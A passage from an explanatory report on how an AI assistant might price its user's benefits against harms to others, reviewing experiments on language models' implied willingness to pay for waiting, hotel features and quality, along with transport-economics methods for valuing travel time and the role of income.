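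Cedro and colleagues then repeated the 60-minute wait with small changes to the prompt. Writing the prompt in the first person cut GPT-4o's price by half, to €2.49, and raised Gemini's sixfold, to €1.19. When the models had to reason before answering, the price fell for all six, with Mixtral's dropping from €7.95 to €0.55, and most models refused free money less often. Mentioning the user's gender changed the price for most models, but by about the same amount for a man as for a woman.

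Changing the language had the largest effect. Claude's price rose to €29.99 in Dutch, and Llama accepted €0.96 in English but rejected every offer up to €1,000 in Chinese. The pattern doesn't fit well with one explanation the researchers considered, that the models were inferring the local cost of living from the language. While debugging, the researchers also found that a single extra space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no in one case.

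Newer models have replaced all six, so the amounts in the table are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do. It would be more useful to know whether later models have more stable defaults.

### Default values for a hotel room

Reusens and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 240 times between a pair of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, with no information about the guest. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel's club, contents of the free minibar, use of a smartphone, and whether the guest could cancel. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (HK$100 is about US$13). The design copies a 2015 study by Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues, who estimated willingness to pay (WTP) from human guests' choices.

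| WTP in HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

Compared with the human guests, all three models undervalued the view and overvalued the club and the right to cancel. Gemini, the newest, came closest to the human values on five of the six attributes, though its value for cancellation was still more than three times the guests'. Reusens and colleagues treat the human values as a reference point, not as the correct answer. Those values also come from a survey, and if hypothetical bias inflated them, the models overvalue the club and cancellation by even more than the table shows.

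Some of the estimates depended heavily on presentation. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and lowered Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. Neutral paraphrases of the prompt barely changed Gemini's values but changed Llama's a great deal, so Gemini, the newer model, seems less sensitive to wording.

Promotional wording changed all three models' valuations. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water to the description of the harbour almost doubled Gemini's value for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. Deleting the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club roughly halved its value. This drop is partly reasonable, because a guest who doesn't know that the club serves breakfast should offer less for it. The sentence about boats and sunsets, however, added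 very little information about the room beyond "harbour view".

The researchers also tried four smaller models but dropped them because the models' choices often followed the order of the options or implied that the guest would rather pay more for the same room.

### One sentence about the user

An assistant usually has some information about its user, such as a profile or an earlier conversation. Reusens and colleagues tested two short descriptions of a guest. One describes a business traveler whose company pays for everything and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The other describes a student who wants to travel the world as cheaply as possible.

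For the business traveller, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room in the experiment. GPT-4o's rose to HK$12,730 and Llama's to HK$9,746. In the human study, business travellers valued club access at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411.

Gemini never had the chance to spend HK$92,562. The figure is so large because Gemini gave price almost no weight once somebody else was paying, which is a sensible reading of the instruction. But the figure is hard to use as *B*, because choices made on the traveller's behalf with someone else's money contain almost no information about what she would give up. To get a usable *B*, the assistant would have to ask what the club would be worth to her if she were paying, or what her employer would agree to spend on it.

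Gemini always chose the cheaper room for the student, and GPT-4o and Llama did so in more than 95% of the choices. Llama's few exceptions implied a WTP of minus HK$190 for the club, meaning that the student would pay to avoid it. Because prices in the experiment moved in steps of HK$400, we can't tell from Gemini's choices whether it would have spent HK$50 on a student's behalf. They do show that it treated "as budget-friendly as possible" as a rule that no amount of comfort could override, whereas a real student who says this probably means something less strict.

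The researchers also gave the models examples of the user's past choices. Three examples of the user picking the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and about 10 for Gemini. Three examples of cheap choices generally lowered the values, but a single one raised GPT-4o's values for everything except the minibar.

Three choices are weak evidence, because people choose an expensive room for many reasons. A tenfold jump is much larger than the hierarchical models described earlier would support.

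Combining descriptions with examples had mixed results. When Llama received the student description with three cheap choices, its values became more plausible, at HK$181 for the club and HK$164 for free cancellation. When Gemini received the business description with three expensive choices, it began to favour higher prices for their own sake, which made it impossible to calculate a meaningful WTP.

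### Twenty-eight models booking the same hotels

Three models are too few to tell whether defaults converge as models improve. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) compared 28 models from eight companies on 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, with room rates from $45 to $1,650. The prompt asked for a one-night booking and described each hotel, but gave no budget or information about the guest. In one task, a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen with a review score of 8.0 out of 10 cost $148, and a four-star hotel in Times Square with a score of 8.2 cost $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the $148 hotel, while DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4 Mini chose the $281 one.

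Five of the 28 models, all small ones that anyone can download, picked whichever hotel was listed first 88% to 100% of the time, even when the order changed. If an assistant used one of these models, the website's listing order would in effect determine which hotel it picked, and any *B* inferred from its choices would be meaningless.

For the 20 models whose choices allowed a reliable estimate, Kireyev calculated the willingness to pay for one more point of review score at a room rate of $250 a night. It ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. At the median, a hotel with a score of 8.3 is worth about $27 a night more than a similar one with a score of 8.2. Given identical choices, the models picked hotels with average prices ranging from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini.

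More capable models chose more consistently, but capability had no clear relation to how much they would pay for quality. GPT-5.4 valued a review point at $107, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at $222, and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, at $500. A company that switched its assistant to a cheaper model from the same family could therefore change the value of *B* severalfold without changing the prompt. The lack of a clear relation also gives little reason to expect newer models to settle on human values by themselves.

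Human valuations appear much lower. Kireyev converted several published studies to the same scale. Research on how review scores affect posted hotel prices implies roughly $2 to $22 per point. Estimates from models of real bookings range from zero to about $30 per point on one platform, or $61 when summed across platforms. Even Gemma2's $68 is above all of these estimates.

Kireyev acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Posted prices depend on supply as well as demand, people have to search for hotels instead of seeing two complete descriptions side by side, and nobody has yet asked people to make the PriceBench choices. Still, the models' median is more than four times the highest human figure, which seems too large a gap for differences in method alone to explain. One plausible cause is that people book with their own money.

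As in the Hong Kong experiment, the dollar amounts depended on the prompt. An instruction to book for a "value-conscious" client raised the value of a review point in all six models that Kireyev tested with it. GPT-5.4 Mini's figure rose from $212 to $427. The models may have taken "value" to mean quality rather than thrift. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure in all five models tested that way, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147.

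Reasoning had a similar effect in the waiting experiment, where it lowered the payment the models required for the user's discomfort. In both cases, it led the models to give more weight to money and less to comfort or quality. This brought them closer to human bookers on hotels but probably took them further from humans on waiting, where most of the prices were already a few euros an hour or less.

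The ranking of the models was fairly stable across prompts, so a designer can use such a test to learn which models lean towards quality and which towards price. But calculating *B* − *S* requires an amount in dollars, and the amounts changed with the wording.

### Predicting what real people would pay

The experiments described so far had no actual user, so they could show that a model's choice was strange but not quite that it was wrong. Market researchers have run a stricter test by giving people and models the same questions and comparing the answers. An early example is *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023), which has been revised more than once since.

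The October 2025 version of Brand and colleagues' paper reports surveys of about 300 Americans for each of several products. Each person made 12 choices between two versions of a toothpaste, laptop or tablet, and could decline to buy either. GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to respond as a randomly selected shopper and answered similar questions many times. The researchers estimated willingness to pay (WTP) from both sets of answers.

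The model's estimates of willingness to pay were fairly close to people's for laptop storage and memory, but much less accurate for other attributes. People would pay $2.60 for fluoride in toothpaste, while the model's answers implied $8.20. Its answers also implied a negative value for a larger laptop screen and for the MacBook brand, both of which people liked, and a positive value for pancake-flavoured toothpaste, which people would have accepted only at a discount of about $7. For a laptop with a built-in projector, which didn't exist, the model's estimate was about $1,074, nearly three times the human figure. The newer GPT-4o gave about $333, which was close to the human figure.

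Other work sometimes overstates these results. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026) says the study found 64–90% agreement between models and people on WTP, but that range covers only storage and memory. The study's 2025 abstract described the model's estimates as realistic and comparable to human ones. In the April 2026 revision, Brand and colleagues say the estimates are often inaccurate and sometimes have the wrong sign, and they recommend using models to supplement human studies, not replace them.

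Fine-tuning the model on answers from a human survey improved its estimates within a product category. After training on answers about ordinary laptops, GPT-3.5 Turbo's value for the projector closely matched people's, and training on answers about ordinary toothpaste made its value for the pancake flavour negative. Training on the laptop answers made most of its estimates for tablets worse.

An assistant needs to predict what one person would pay, and the results for groups of people are discouraging. In the human survey, respondents with incomes under $50,000 would pay $17.80 for another gigabyte of memory, and those with incomes over $150,000 would pay $19.40. When the prompt stated the customer's income, the model's figures were −$4.40 for the lower income group and $99.60 for the higher. The model greatly exaggerated a small difference, much as the models in the hotel experiment did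 with the student and the business traveller.

Further training on human data produced the opposite error. The model learned something about the average customer but almost nothing about how customers differ. Women valued a MacBook at $249 more than a comparable Surface laptop, while men valued it at $50 less than the Surface. The trained model put the MacBook's premium at $57 for women and $45 for men.

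The poor match for individuals in *PRISM-X* supports the same conclusion. In *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026), GPT-4o predicted choices between vaccines in a survey of 1,971 people barely better than guessing. The model received only the attributes of the vaccines, so it could not tell respondents apart, but it also seems to have been poor at predicting what the typical respondent would choose.

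*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories, which differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions, and picked the life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could achieve this by always picking the majority's choice, without predicting how individuals differ. If 70% of people prefer life A, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that a recent model can supply a reasonable default for some broad trade-offs, but weaker evidence that it can tailor *B* to a user.

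*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used language models to predict how much money people would want for giving up digital and traditional goods. Predictions improved significantly when the models received detailed information about a person beyond demographics, while changing the prompting strategy made only a marginal difference. Accuracy still varied between goods and between demographic groups. A record of what the user has said and done is therefore a better basis for an estimate than a label such as "student".

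Using a model in place of human respondents also raises more general objections. James Bisbee and colleagues compared simulated answers with those of real survey participants. According to *Computational KJ-Ho*, 48% of the statistical relationships estimated from the simulated answers differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those that differed had the opposite sign. Identical prompts also produced different results at different times, so a designer who tests a model once can't assume the result will hold.

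George Gui and Olivier Toubia argue that when a researcher changes the price in a prompt and leaves other details unstated, the model may fill in those details differently, for example by assuming that rival products have become more expensive too. The price increase then has less effect on the model's choices than it should, which would inflate every WTP estimated from them. In PriceBench, several models rated slightly more expensive rooms above the cheapest ones, which suggests that they treated a low price as a sign of poor quality.

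Models may also differ from people in how they treat delay. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) cites a finding by Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh that GPT-4 is markedly more impatient than human participants. An assistant with that bias would undervalue benefits that its user receives later. The paper's published version acknowledges that replacing human answers with simulated ones introduces bias, and it proposes a statistical method for combining the two, which still requires some human answers.

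### Effects on the assistant's choices

If an assistant used the six models' prices for waiting to choose between the two routes, it would value twelve minutes at between 4 cents and €2.22. At any recent exchange rate, this whole range is below the $3 external cost, so the assistant would send every user by the slower route, including someone late for an interview. The scenario described a user with a free day and a comfortable waiting room, and an hour on such a day may well be worth little. An assistant that applied the same values on a busy morning would undervalue its user's time.

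Most models make the opposite error with hotels, putting too high a value on review scores. Two hotels might cost the user the same, but one has a review score half a point higher and imposes $40 more in costs on other people, perhaps because its guests arrive by taxi through a residential street. The highest human estimate puts half a point at about $30, so the assistant should choose the lower-rated hotel. Of the 20 models in PriceBench with reliable estimates, 19 value half a point at more than $40, so an assistant using their values would choose the higher-rated one. The median value is $134, and an assistant using it would accept up to that much harm to others for the same half point.

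No single correction would fix both errors. If a designer scaled down every estimate of *B* because the models overvalue hotel quality, the estimates for the user's time, which are already too low, would fall further. The designer would need to check each kind of benefit separately against human data, and repeat the checks whenever the company changed the model.

If an assistant overvalues quality in ordinary shopping, the user sees the result on her bill and can complain. But when the two hotels cost her the same, she gets the better room and other people bear the $40, so she has no reason to notice the mistake. A hotel could also exploit this by adding sunsets to its description, which could raise the value Gemini assigns to the view from about HK$250 to nearly HK$500. The assistant would then accept nearly HK$500 of harm to others for the view, even though the room had not changed.

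Errors about particular kinds of people would also change how much harm an assistant accepts on each user's behalf. With Gemini's values, an assistant would tolerate up to HK$92,562 of harm to get a business traveller into the hotel club, but none to get a student in. Richer users tend to pay more for the same thing because an extra dollar matters less to them, but in the human study, business travellers valued the club only about a quarter more than leisure travellers did. A model that guesses from a one-line description can greatly exaggerate that difference.

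A model's default can still serve as a starting estimate, like the prior an assistant uses to choose which question to ask. The designer could present the same choice to the model in several wordings and in both orders, compare the results with any available human data, and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. The spread would be very wide for the dollar value of an hour. If the user says whether she would pay $3 to arrive 12 minutes sooner, her answer should count for far more than the model's guess.

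## Putting a price on the user's time

Much of what an assistant does for its user saves her time. It finds a quicker route, waits on hold with the bank, or fills in a form that would have taken her an evening. These savings rarely come with a price, so to include them in *B* the assistant needs the user's value of time, which is the amount she would pay to save an hour. Language models' own defaults are little help, since they ranged from €0.20 to €11.09 an hour across the six models in the waiting experiment. Transport economists have studied the question since the 1960s, because saved time is a large part of the case for most new roads, and governments publish hourly rates that an assistant could start from.

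### A money budget and a time budget

In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people have limited money and limited time, and can turn time into money by working. If a person can choose how long she works, and doesn't mind whether she spends an hour working or travelling, she can use any hour she saves on travel to work, so that hour is worth her hourly wage.

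Most people do mind. In 1971, Allan DeSerpa extended the theory by letting the person like or dislike the way she spends each hour, and by setting a minimum time for some activities. She can't cross town faster than the route allows, for instance. To combine the two accounts, let her utility *U* depend on her spending *X* and on her hours of leisure *L*, work *H* and travel *T*. With a wage *w* and other income *Y*, she faces three constraints:

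*X* = *wH* + *Y* (money)

*L* + *H* + *T* = 24 (time)

*T* ≥ *T*ₘᵢₙ (the shortest possible trip)

Let λ be the extra utility she would get from one more dollar, μ from one more hour in the day, and κ (kappa) from cutting an hour off the shortest possible trip. When she has divided up her day as well as she can,

*U*_H + λ*w* = μ and *U*_T + κ = μ,

where *U*_H and *U*_T are the utility of one more hour spent working or travelling, apart from any pay, and are negative if she dislikes it. According to the first equation, an extra hour of work is worth as much to her as an extra hour of free time, once she counts the pay. An extra hour of travel is worth less than that by κ, so she travels no longer than she has to. Dividing by λ converts utility into dollars, and the value of saving an hour of travel is

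κ/λ = *w* + *U*_H/λ − *U*_T/λ.

The value of saving a traveler an hour is her hourly wage, plus whatever she would pay for the enjoyment of an hour's work, minus whatever she would pay for the enjoyment of an hour's travel. Suppose she takes home $24 an hour and puts the unpleasantness of an hour's work at $8. An extra hour in her day is then worth $16. If she puts the unpleasantness of an hour in traffic at $4, saving that hour is worth $20. If she puts the enjoyment of an hour's reading on the train at $10, saving that hour is worth only $6. The value can be negative, as for someone who rides a steam railway for pleasure.

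The first equation holds only if she can choose her hours. A salaried employee can't sell a spare 12 minutes to her employer, so her wage doesn't determine what that time is worth. An overworked parent may value a free hour at far more than she earns, and someone who can't get as many shifts as she wants may value it at less. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) gives two more reasons personal travel time tends to be worth less than pay. Taxes and benefits make up part of what an employer spends on a worker, and a worker's earnings often support relatives who earn nothing.

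The logit model described earlier estimates the same ratio. Its weight on minutes reflects κ and its weight on price reflects λ, so dividing the first by the second gives a value of time. Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Updating the Value of Travel Time* that economists usually assume λ falls as income rises. Richer people should therefore be willing to pay more to save an hour, even if they enjoy their time no more than anyone else.

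### Official rates in the United States and Britain

The American rates are shares of income. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *VOT Guidance Revision 1*, from 2003, sets them at 50% of hourly earnings for local personal travel, 70% for personal travel between cities, and 100% for business travel. The Department chose these shares in 1997 and has kept them since. For personal trips it takes the income of the median household and divides by 2,080 hours, which is 52 weeks of 40 hours. For business trips it uses the median wage plus benefits and payroll taxes, because the employer is the one who loses the hour. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) gives these amounts in 2023 dollars:

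| Kind of time | Share of hourly income | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Local personal travel, including commuting | 50% | $19.40 |
| Long-distance personal travel | 70% | $27.10 |
| Business travel | 100% of pay and benefits | $33.50 |
| Walking, cycling, waiting, standing, changing vehicles | 100% | $38.80 |

The rate for business travel is lower than the rate for waiting because it is based on a single worker's pay, while the waiting rate is based on the income of a whole household.

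The U.S. Department of Transportation updated its values to 2024 dollars in December 2025. A worked example in its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the Nationally Significant Multimodal Freight and Highway* (2026) prices drivers' time at $21.80 an hour. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists $21.80 as the federal rate for local personal travel and $28.20 as the rate for trips between cities. These rates are inconsistent if the local rate is 50% of hourly income and the intercity rate is 70%, because an intercity rate of $28.20 would then imply a local rate of about $20.10. The $21.80 is more likely an average over personal and business trips, which was $21.10 in the 2024 edition. A designer who wants the current American rate for local personal travel should probably use about $20. The calculations below use $19.40, but $20.10 would lead to the same choices.

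Britain measures the value of time directly. The Department for Transport publishes the values in its Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG), with separate figures for business trips, commuting and other personal travel. The current passenger values come from a national study in 2014 and 2015 in which travellers chose between quicker and cheaper journeys. Their choices implied a value of about £11 an hour for commuting and £5 an hour for other personal trips, in 2014 prices. The Department raises these values in step with income.

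TAG's December 2025 update concerns freight and values an hour of a heavy lorry's time at £87. It affects an assistant's users only indirectly. An extra car delays lorries too, so the Department also raised its interim estimates of congestion costs, which feed into *S*, by 10% to 15% on average.

### Three users and the same two routes

Following the American convention, an assistant that knows roughly what its user's household earns could value an hour of the user's time by dividing annual income by 2,080 and taking half. For a user on $30,000 a year, the result is $7.21 an hour, so the 12 minutes that the fast route saves are worth $1.44. They are worth $2.88 to a user on $60,000 and $7.21 to one on $150,000. The fast route costs other people $3, so the assistant sends users that way only if their household income is above $62,400, which of these three includes only the richest.

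Under this rule, doubling a person's income doubles the value of their time, which economists call an income elasticity of 1.0. The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledges that some studies have found lower elasticities for personal travel. It keeps 1.0 partly for consistency. The value of time on business travel rises in proportion to pay by definition, so a lower elasticity for personal travel would widen the gap between the two every year.

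That reasoning suits a government updating its tables, but an assistant has to compare users who are alive at the same time. Such comparisons usually give elasticities well below one, including in the last two British national studies and the latest Dutch one, according to Dekker and colleagues. Poor measurement of income may partly explain why these estimates fall below one. Respondents report their income in wide bands, and incomes differ less after taxes and benefits than before. When researchers reanalysed the 2014–15 British data with taxes and benefits included, they got an elasticity closer to one.

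The choice of elasticity matters for the user in the middle. The table values the 12 minutes at elasticities of 1.0 and 0.5, with an hour set at the official $19.40 for a median-income household in both cases. The last column uses $19.40 an hour for everyone.

| Household income | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 0.5 | One value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1.44 (slow) | $2.37 (slow) | $3.88 (fast) |
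| $60,000 | $2.88 (slow) | $3.35 (fast) | $3.88 (fast) |
| $150,000 | $7.21 (fast) | $5.29 (fast) | $3.88 (fast) |

### One value for everyone's leisure

Governments use the values in the last column. A British traffic model may divide drivers into three income groups to predict who will pay a congestion charge, but since 1987 officials have used a single standard value of leisure time to add up the benefits of such schemes. National studies in 2003 and 2015 both recommended that the Department for Transport vary the value with income for large projects and for projects that charge users, but it still uses one value.

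The main reason is fairness. Train passengers tend to be richer than bus passengers, and Londoners richer than people in the north of England. Dekker and colleagues point out that if officials counted each traveller's own willingness to pay, investment would shift towards railways and London unless schemes elsewhere served many more people. Officials could correct for this by giving more weight to benefits for poorer households, but they would have to work out who gains in the end. A faster bus can raise rents along its route, for example, so that some of the benefit goes to landlords. The U.S. Department of Transportation has no recommended way to apply such weights, and regards its national averages as a partial or even full substitute for them.

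Another reason is that planners seldom know the incomes of the people who will use a road, and different people will use it over its lifetime.

A single value of time can also lead planners to choose the wrong project. Dekker and colleagues imagine a poor housing estate that could get either a tram or a better bus service. The tram is faster, but its tickets are much more expensive, and the residents would rather save money than time. A standard value overstates what the extra speed is worth to them, so the tram may score higher in the analysis even though they would prefer the bus.

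An assistant can make the same mistake. If the fast route had a $3 toll, and the user earning $30,000 a year valued the 12 minutes at $1.44, an assistant using the standard value of time would spend $3 of her money on something worth about half as much to her. When the user pays a cost herself, the assistant should use her own value of time.

The case for using the standard value is stronger when other people bear the cost. Suppose the whole $3 is delay to other drivers, valued at the official rate of $19.40 an hour. That is about 9 minutes of their time. If the assistant values its user's time at the same rate, it is comparing her 12 minutes with their 9. If it uses half of each user's hourly income instead, a minute for a user on $150,000 counts for almost twice as much as a stranger's minute, and a minute for a user on $30,000 counts for little more than a third as much. A designer may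 have reasons to accept this, but should notice that the two sides of *B* − *S* then value time at different rates.

### What people pay when the choice is real

Most of the evidence behind the British rates comes from surveys, and what people say in surveys can differ from what they do. *The Value of Time in the United States* (2020), by Ariel Goldszmidt, John List, Robert Metcalfe and colleagues, instead reports two field experiments with the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which riders made ordinary decisions about whether to spend their own money on a car. It uses random variation in the waiting times and prices that riders faced, with more than 14 million observations from American cities.

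The estimate comes from comparing how waiting times and fares affect demand. Suppose that one more minute of waiting deters as many riders as adding 32 cents to the fare. A minute is then worth 32 cents to riders who are close to changing their minds, or about $19 an hour. Goldszmidt and colleagues report roughly this figure, which is about 75% of the average after-tax wage, or about 100% of the median. As the theory predicts, the value was higher when riders probably had better uses for their time.

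Goldszmidt and colleagues conclude that the American government undervalues time. Their figure is higher than the 2016 guidance's rate for local personal travel, about $14 an hour. But their experiments measured waiting, and their figure is lower than the roughly $27 the same guidance would give for that. Neither comparison is quite fair. The official waiting rate is meant for someone standing at a bus stop, whereas a Lyft rider can often wait indoors and use a phone. People who open a ride-hailing app may also be richer than average, or in more of a hurry. The result is strong evidence of what such riders will pay to wait less, but weaker evidence of what drivers will pay for a faster road.

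In 2005, David Brownstone and Kenneth Small reviewed studies of two motorways in southern California where drivers could pay to use a faster lane. Drivers' actual choices on the morning commute implied that they valued their time at $20 to $40 an hour, while answers to hypothetical questions implied less than half as much. This is the reverse of the usual hypothetical bias, in which people state higher values than their choices imply.

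One explanation is that drivers overestimate the time they lose in traffic. Suppose a driver pays $4 for a lane that saves her 10 minutes but believes it saves 20. Her choice implies that she values her time at $24 an hour or more. If a survey asks what she would pay to save 20 minutes, she may answer about $4, which implies only $12 an hour. An assistant that tells its user how many minutes she would actually save may therefore find her less willing to pay than her past behaviour suggests. It should also be cautious about dividing her stated value of time by 1.21, because that correction comes from studies of consumer goods and could make this kind of error worse.

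Other summaries of the evidence give lower values. *Travel Time* reports that researchers usually value personal travel time at 25% to 50% of wages. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a critic of road-building, argues that most congestion studies use 50% to 100%, which it considers more than motorists will usually pay for small time savings. For a user who earns $30 an hour, 25% to 100% of her wage is $7.50 to $30, and the break-even value of $15 is well inside that range. The published evidence doesn't determine which route she should take, so the assistant needs to learn something about her or her trip.

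### Waiting, lateness and single minutes

The price of a user's time depends on what the user is doing, as DeSerpa's term for the unpleasantness of travel implies. Under the American rates, a minute of waiting or walking counts as two minutes of riding. A bus journey with a 10-minute wait and a 20-minute ride takes 30 minutes, and one with a 2-minute wait and a 32-minute ride takes 34. But when waiting counts double, the first is equivalent to 40 minutes of riding and the second to 36, so the assistant should suggest the slower journey.

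Travellers also dislike not knowing when they will arrive. Many leave early in case of delays, and waste the extra time when there are none. The Department for Transport measures unreliability by the standard deviation of journey times, or how much they vary around their average. For cars, it values a minute of standard deviation at 0.4 times a minute of travel. Suppose the fast route saves the user 12 minutes on average, but its standard deviation is 10 minutes larger than the slow route's. The extra uncertainty cancels 4 of the 12 minutes. If the fast route costs others $3, her break-even value of time rises from $15 to $22.50 an hour.

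This is less settled than the value of time itself, and the U.S. Department of Transportation recommends no particular method for it. Standard deviation is also a poor guide when the user has a deadline. If she is catching a flight, arriving 10 minutes early helps her very little, but arriving 10 minutes late could make her miss the whole trip. An assistant that can see her booking should estimate the chance that she misses her flight on each route.

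Small time savings are also hard to price, because some researchers think people get almost nothing from them. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives the example of a level crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. With an average of 1.52 people per car and time valued at $21.80 an hour, replacing the crossing with a bridge would save travellers time worth $403,155 a year. But nobody would save more than a couple of minutes on any one crossing, and if two minutes were worth nothing, the estimated annual saving would be zero.

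The Department's 2016 guidance rejects a minimum because nobody has shown where it would lie and because every large saving is made up of smaller ones. If savings under five minutes counted as zero, six road improvements that each saved two minutes would have no value when assessed separately, but a single project that saved the same 12 minutes would have value.

A constant rate can be right on average even if saving one minute usually doesn't get the user to her destination any sooner. Suppose she walks to a stop where a bus leaves every 10 minutes, and the assistant gets her out of the house a minute sooner. Nine times out of ten, she just waits a minute longer. The tenth time, she catches the previous bus and arrives 10 minutes earlier. On average, she arrives one minute earlier.

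A road planner has to use an average value for a saved minute, because the planner can't tell which travellers will catch an earlier bus as a result. An assistant with access to the timetable and the user's calendar can often work out when the minute will make that difference. If it does so on one morning in ten, the assistant should value the minute highly on that morning and at almost nothing on the other nine, especially if saving it would harm other people.

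### Time saved on forms and chores

Nobody publishes an official rate for time spent on paperwork, but the theory gives some guidance on whether the values for travel time carry over. An extra hour in the user's day is worth the same to her whether the assistant frees it by shortening a drive or by filling in a form. But the value of saving time also depends on how much she dislikes what she would otherwise be doing. A user who finds forms worse than driving would pay more to avoid an hour of forms than an hour of driving, and one who enjoys cooking might pay very little to have dinner delivered.

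The assistant can therefore start from the value she puts on her driving time and ask how driving compares with filling out forms. If she would give up 45 minutes of driving to escape 30 minutes of forms, and values her driving time at $20 an hour, then avoiding the forms is worth $15 to her, or $30 an hour. The assistant can also use what she pays for help. Someone who hires an accountant for $150 to avoid a five-hour tax return values that time at $30 an hour or more, unless she is really paying for fewer mistakes.

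The value of saved time can depend more on when it is saved than on what the user would have been doing. An assistant that frees 20 minutes before a deadline helps its user more than one that frees 20 minutes on an empty Sunday. Travel rates average over many trips, which hides these differences, and chores have no average rate.

### GPT-4o ranks thirteen routes

A designer could try using a language model to estimate the user's value of time from a description of her and her trip. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) tested GPT-4o on this task in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, using a survey that John Calfee and colleagues published in 2001. Drivers in the survey ranked 13 routes that differed in toll, journey time and whether there were trucks on the road.

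Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task but varied the description of the imagined driver. The driver earned $15, $25, $35 or $50 an hour, was a man or a woman in their 20s or 50s, had or lacked a degree, and was travelling for business, commuting, leisure or personal reasons. The researchers also used six versions of the tolls. GPT-4o produced 60 rankings for each of the 768 combinations, and the researchers fitted a logit model for rankings to estimate the value of time.

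With the original tolls, GPT-4o valued time at an average of $7.92 an hour. This is close overall to the human figures, which range from $6.02 to $10.56 after adjusting for inflation. At $7.92 an hour, the 12 minutes in the running example are worth $1.58, and every such driver would take the slow route. Yan and colleagues note that these human values are lower than most, including the official American rate, and suggest that the survey's design may be why.

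The model's value of time rose only weakly with income, from $6.74 for a driver on $15 an hour to $8.77 for one on $50, an increase of 30%. Its income elasticity stayed below 0.3 with every set of tolls, which is lower than Yan and colleagues report for people. Its values for leisure trips were only 10% to 14% lower than for business trips, whereas the American rates for local personal travel are about 40% lower than for business travel. Its values were also 3% to 7% higher for a man than for a woman on the same wage, so an assistant using them would accept slightly more harm to others on a man's behalf.

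In the hotel experiments, by contrast, a one-line description of the guest greatly changed the models' values. GPT-4o's weak response to a stated wage therefore does not show that models in general underreact to what they learn about a user.

The tolls affected GPT-4o's value of time far more than the driver's characteristics did. For a woman in her 20s with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business, the paper's regression results imply that the model valued an hour at about $8 with the original tolls, which averaged $6.60 for each hour saved. That value rose to about $28 when the tolls averaged $29.10, and to about $43 when they averaged $48.50. Yan and colleagues count this as a human trait because people's answers also rise with the prices on offer, but they don't compare the size of the two effects. The model may agree with people in large part because it saw the same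 prices.

With GPT-4o's values, an assistant would price this driver's 12 minutes at about $1.60 after seeing a list of low-toll roads and $8.60 after a list of high-toll ones, so it would send her the slow way in the first case and the fast way in the second. A newer model might be more consistent. A designer can check by multiplying all the tolls by the same factor and seeing whether the value of time changes too.

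## Why the same benefit counts for more when the user is rich

Two users may be equally glad to get home 12 minutes early. Under the American convention, those minutes are worth $7.21 if the user's household earns $150,000 a year and $1.44 if it earns $30,000, so only the richer user gets the fast route. Her minutes may be worth more in dollars only because she would miss the money less.

### From a gain in well-being to a sum of money

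Let *u*(*y*) be the well-being a person gets from an income of *y*, and let *g* be the extra well-being she gets from arriving sooner. Her willingness to pay, *W*, is the payment that would exactly use up the gain:

*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y* − *W*) = *g*.

Giving up a few dollars barely changes how much the next dollar matters to her. For a small *W*, the left side is therefore close to *W* · *u*′(*y*), where *u*′(*y*) is her marginal utility of money, and

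*W* ≈ *g* / *u*′(*y*).

Economists usually assume that the marginal utility of money falls by the same percentage, η, whenever income rises by 1%. This means that *u*′(*y*) = *k* · *y*^(−η) for some constant *k*, so

*W* ≈ (*g*/*k*) · *y*^η.

If two people get the same gain in well-being and one has five times the other's income, the richer person is willing to pay 5^η times as much for it. That is 5 times as much at η = 1 and about 9.5 times at η = 1.4. The two would offer the same amount only at η = 0, where an extra dollar adds the same well-being for everyone.

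The approximation works for a $3 detour but not for large sums. If η is 1 and the formula gives $15,000 as the amount a user on $30,000 would pay for an operation, the exact answer is about $11,800, because each dollar she gives up makes the next one harder to spare.

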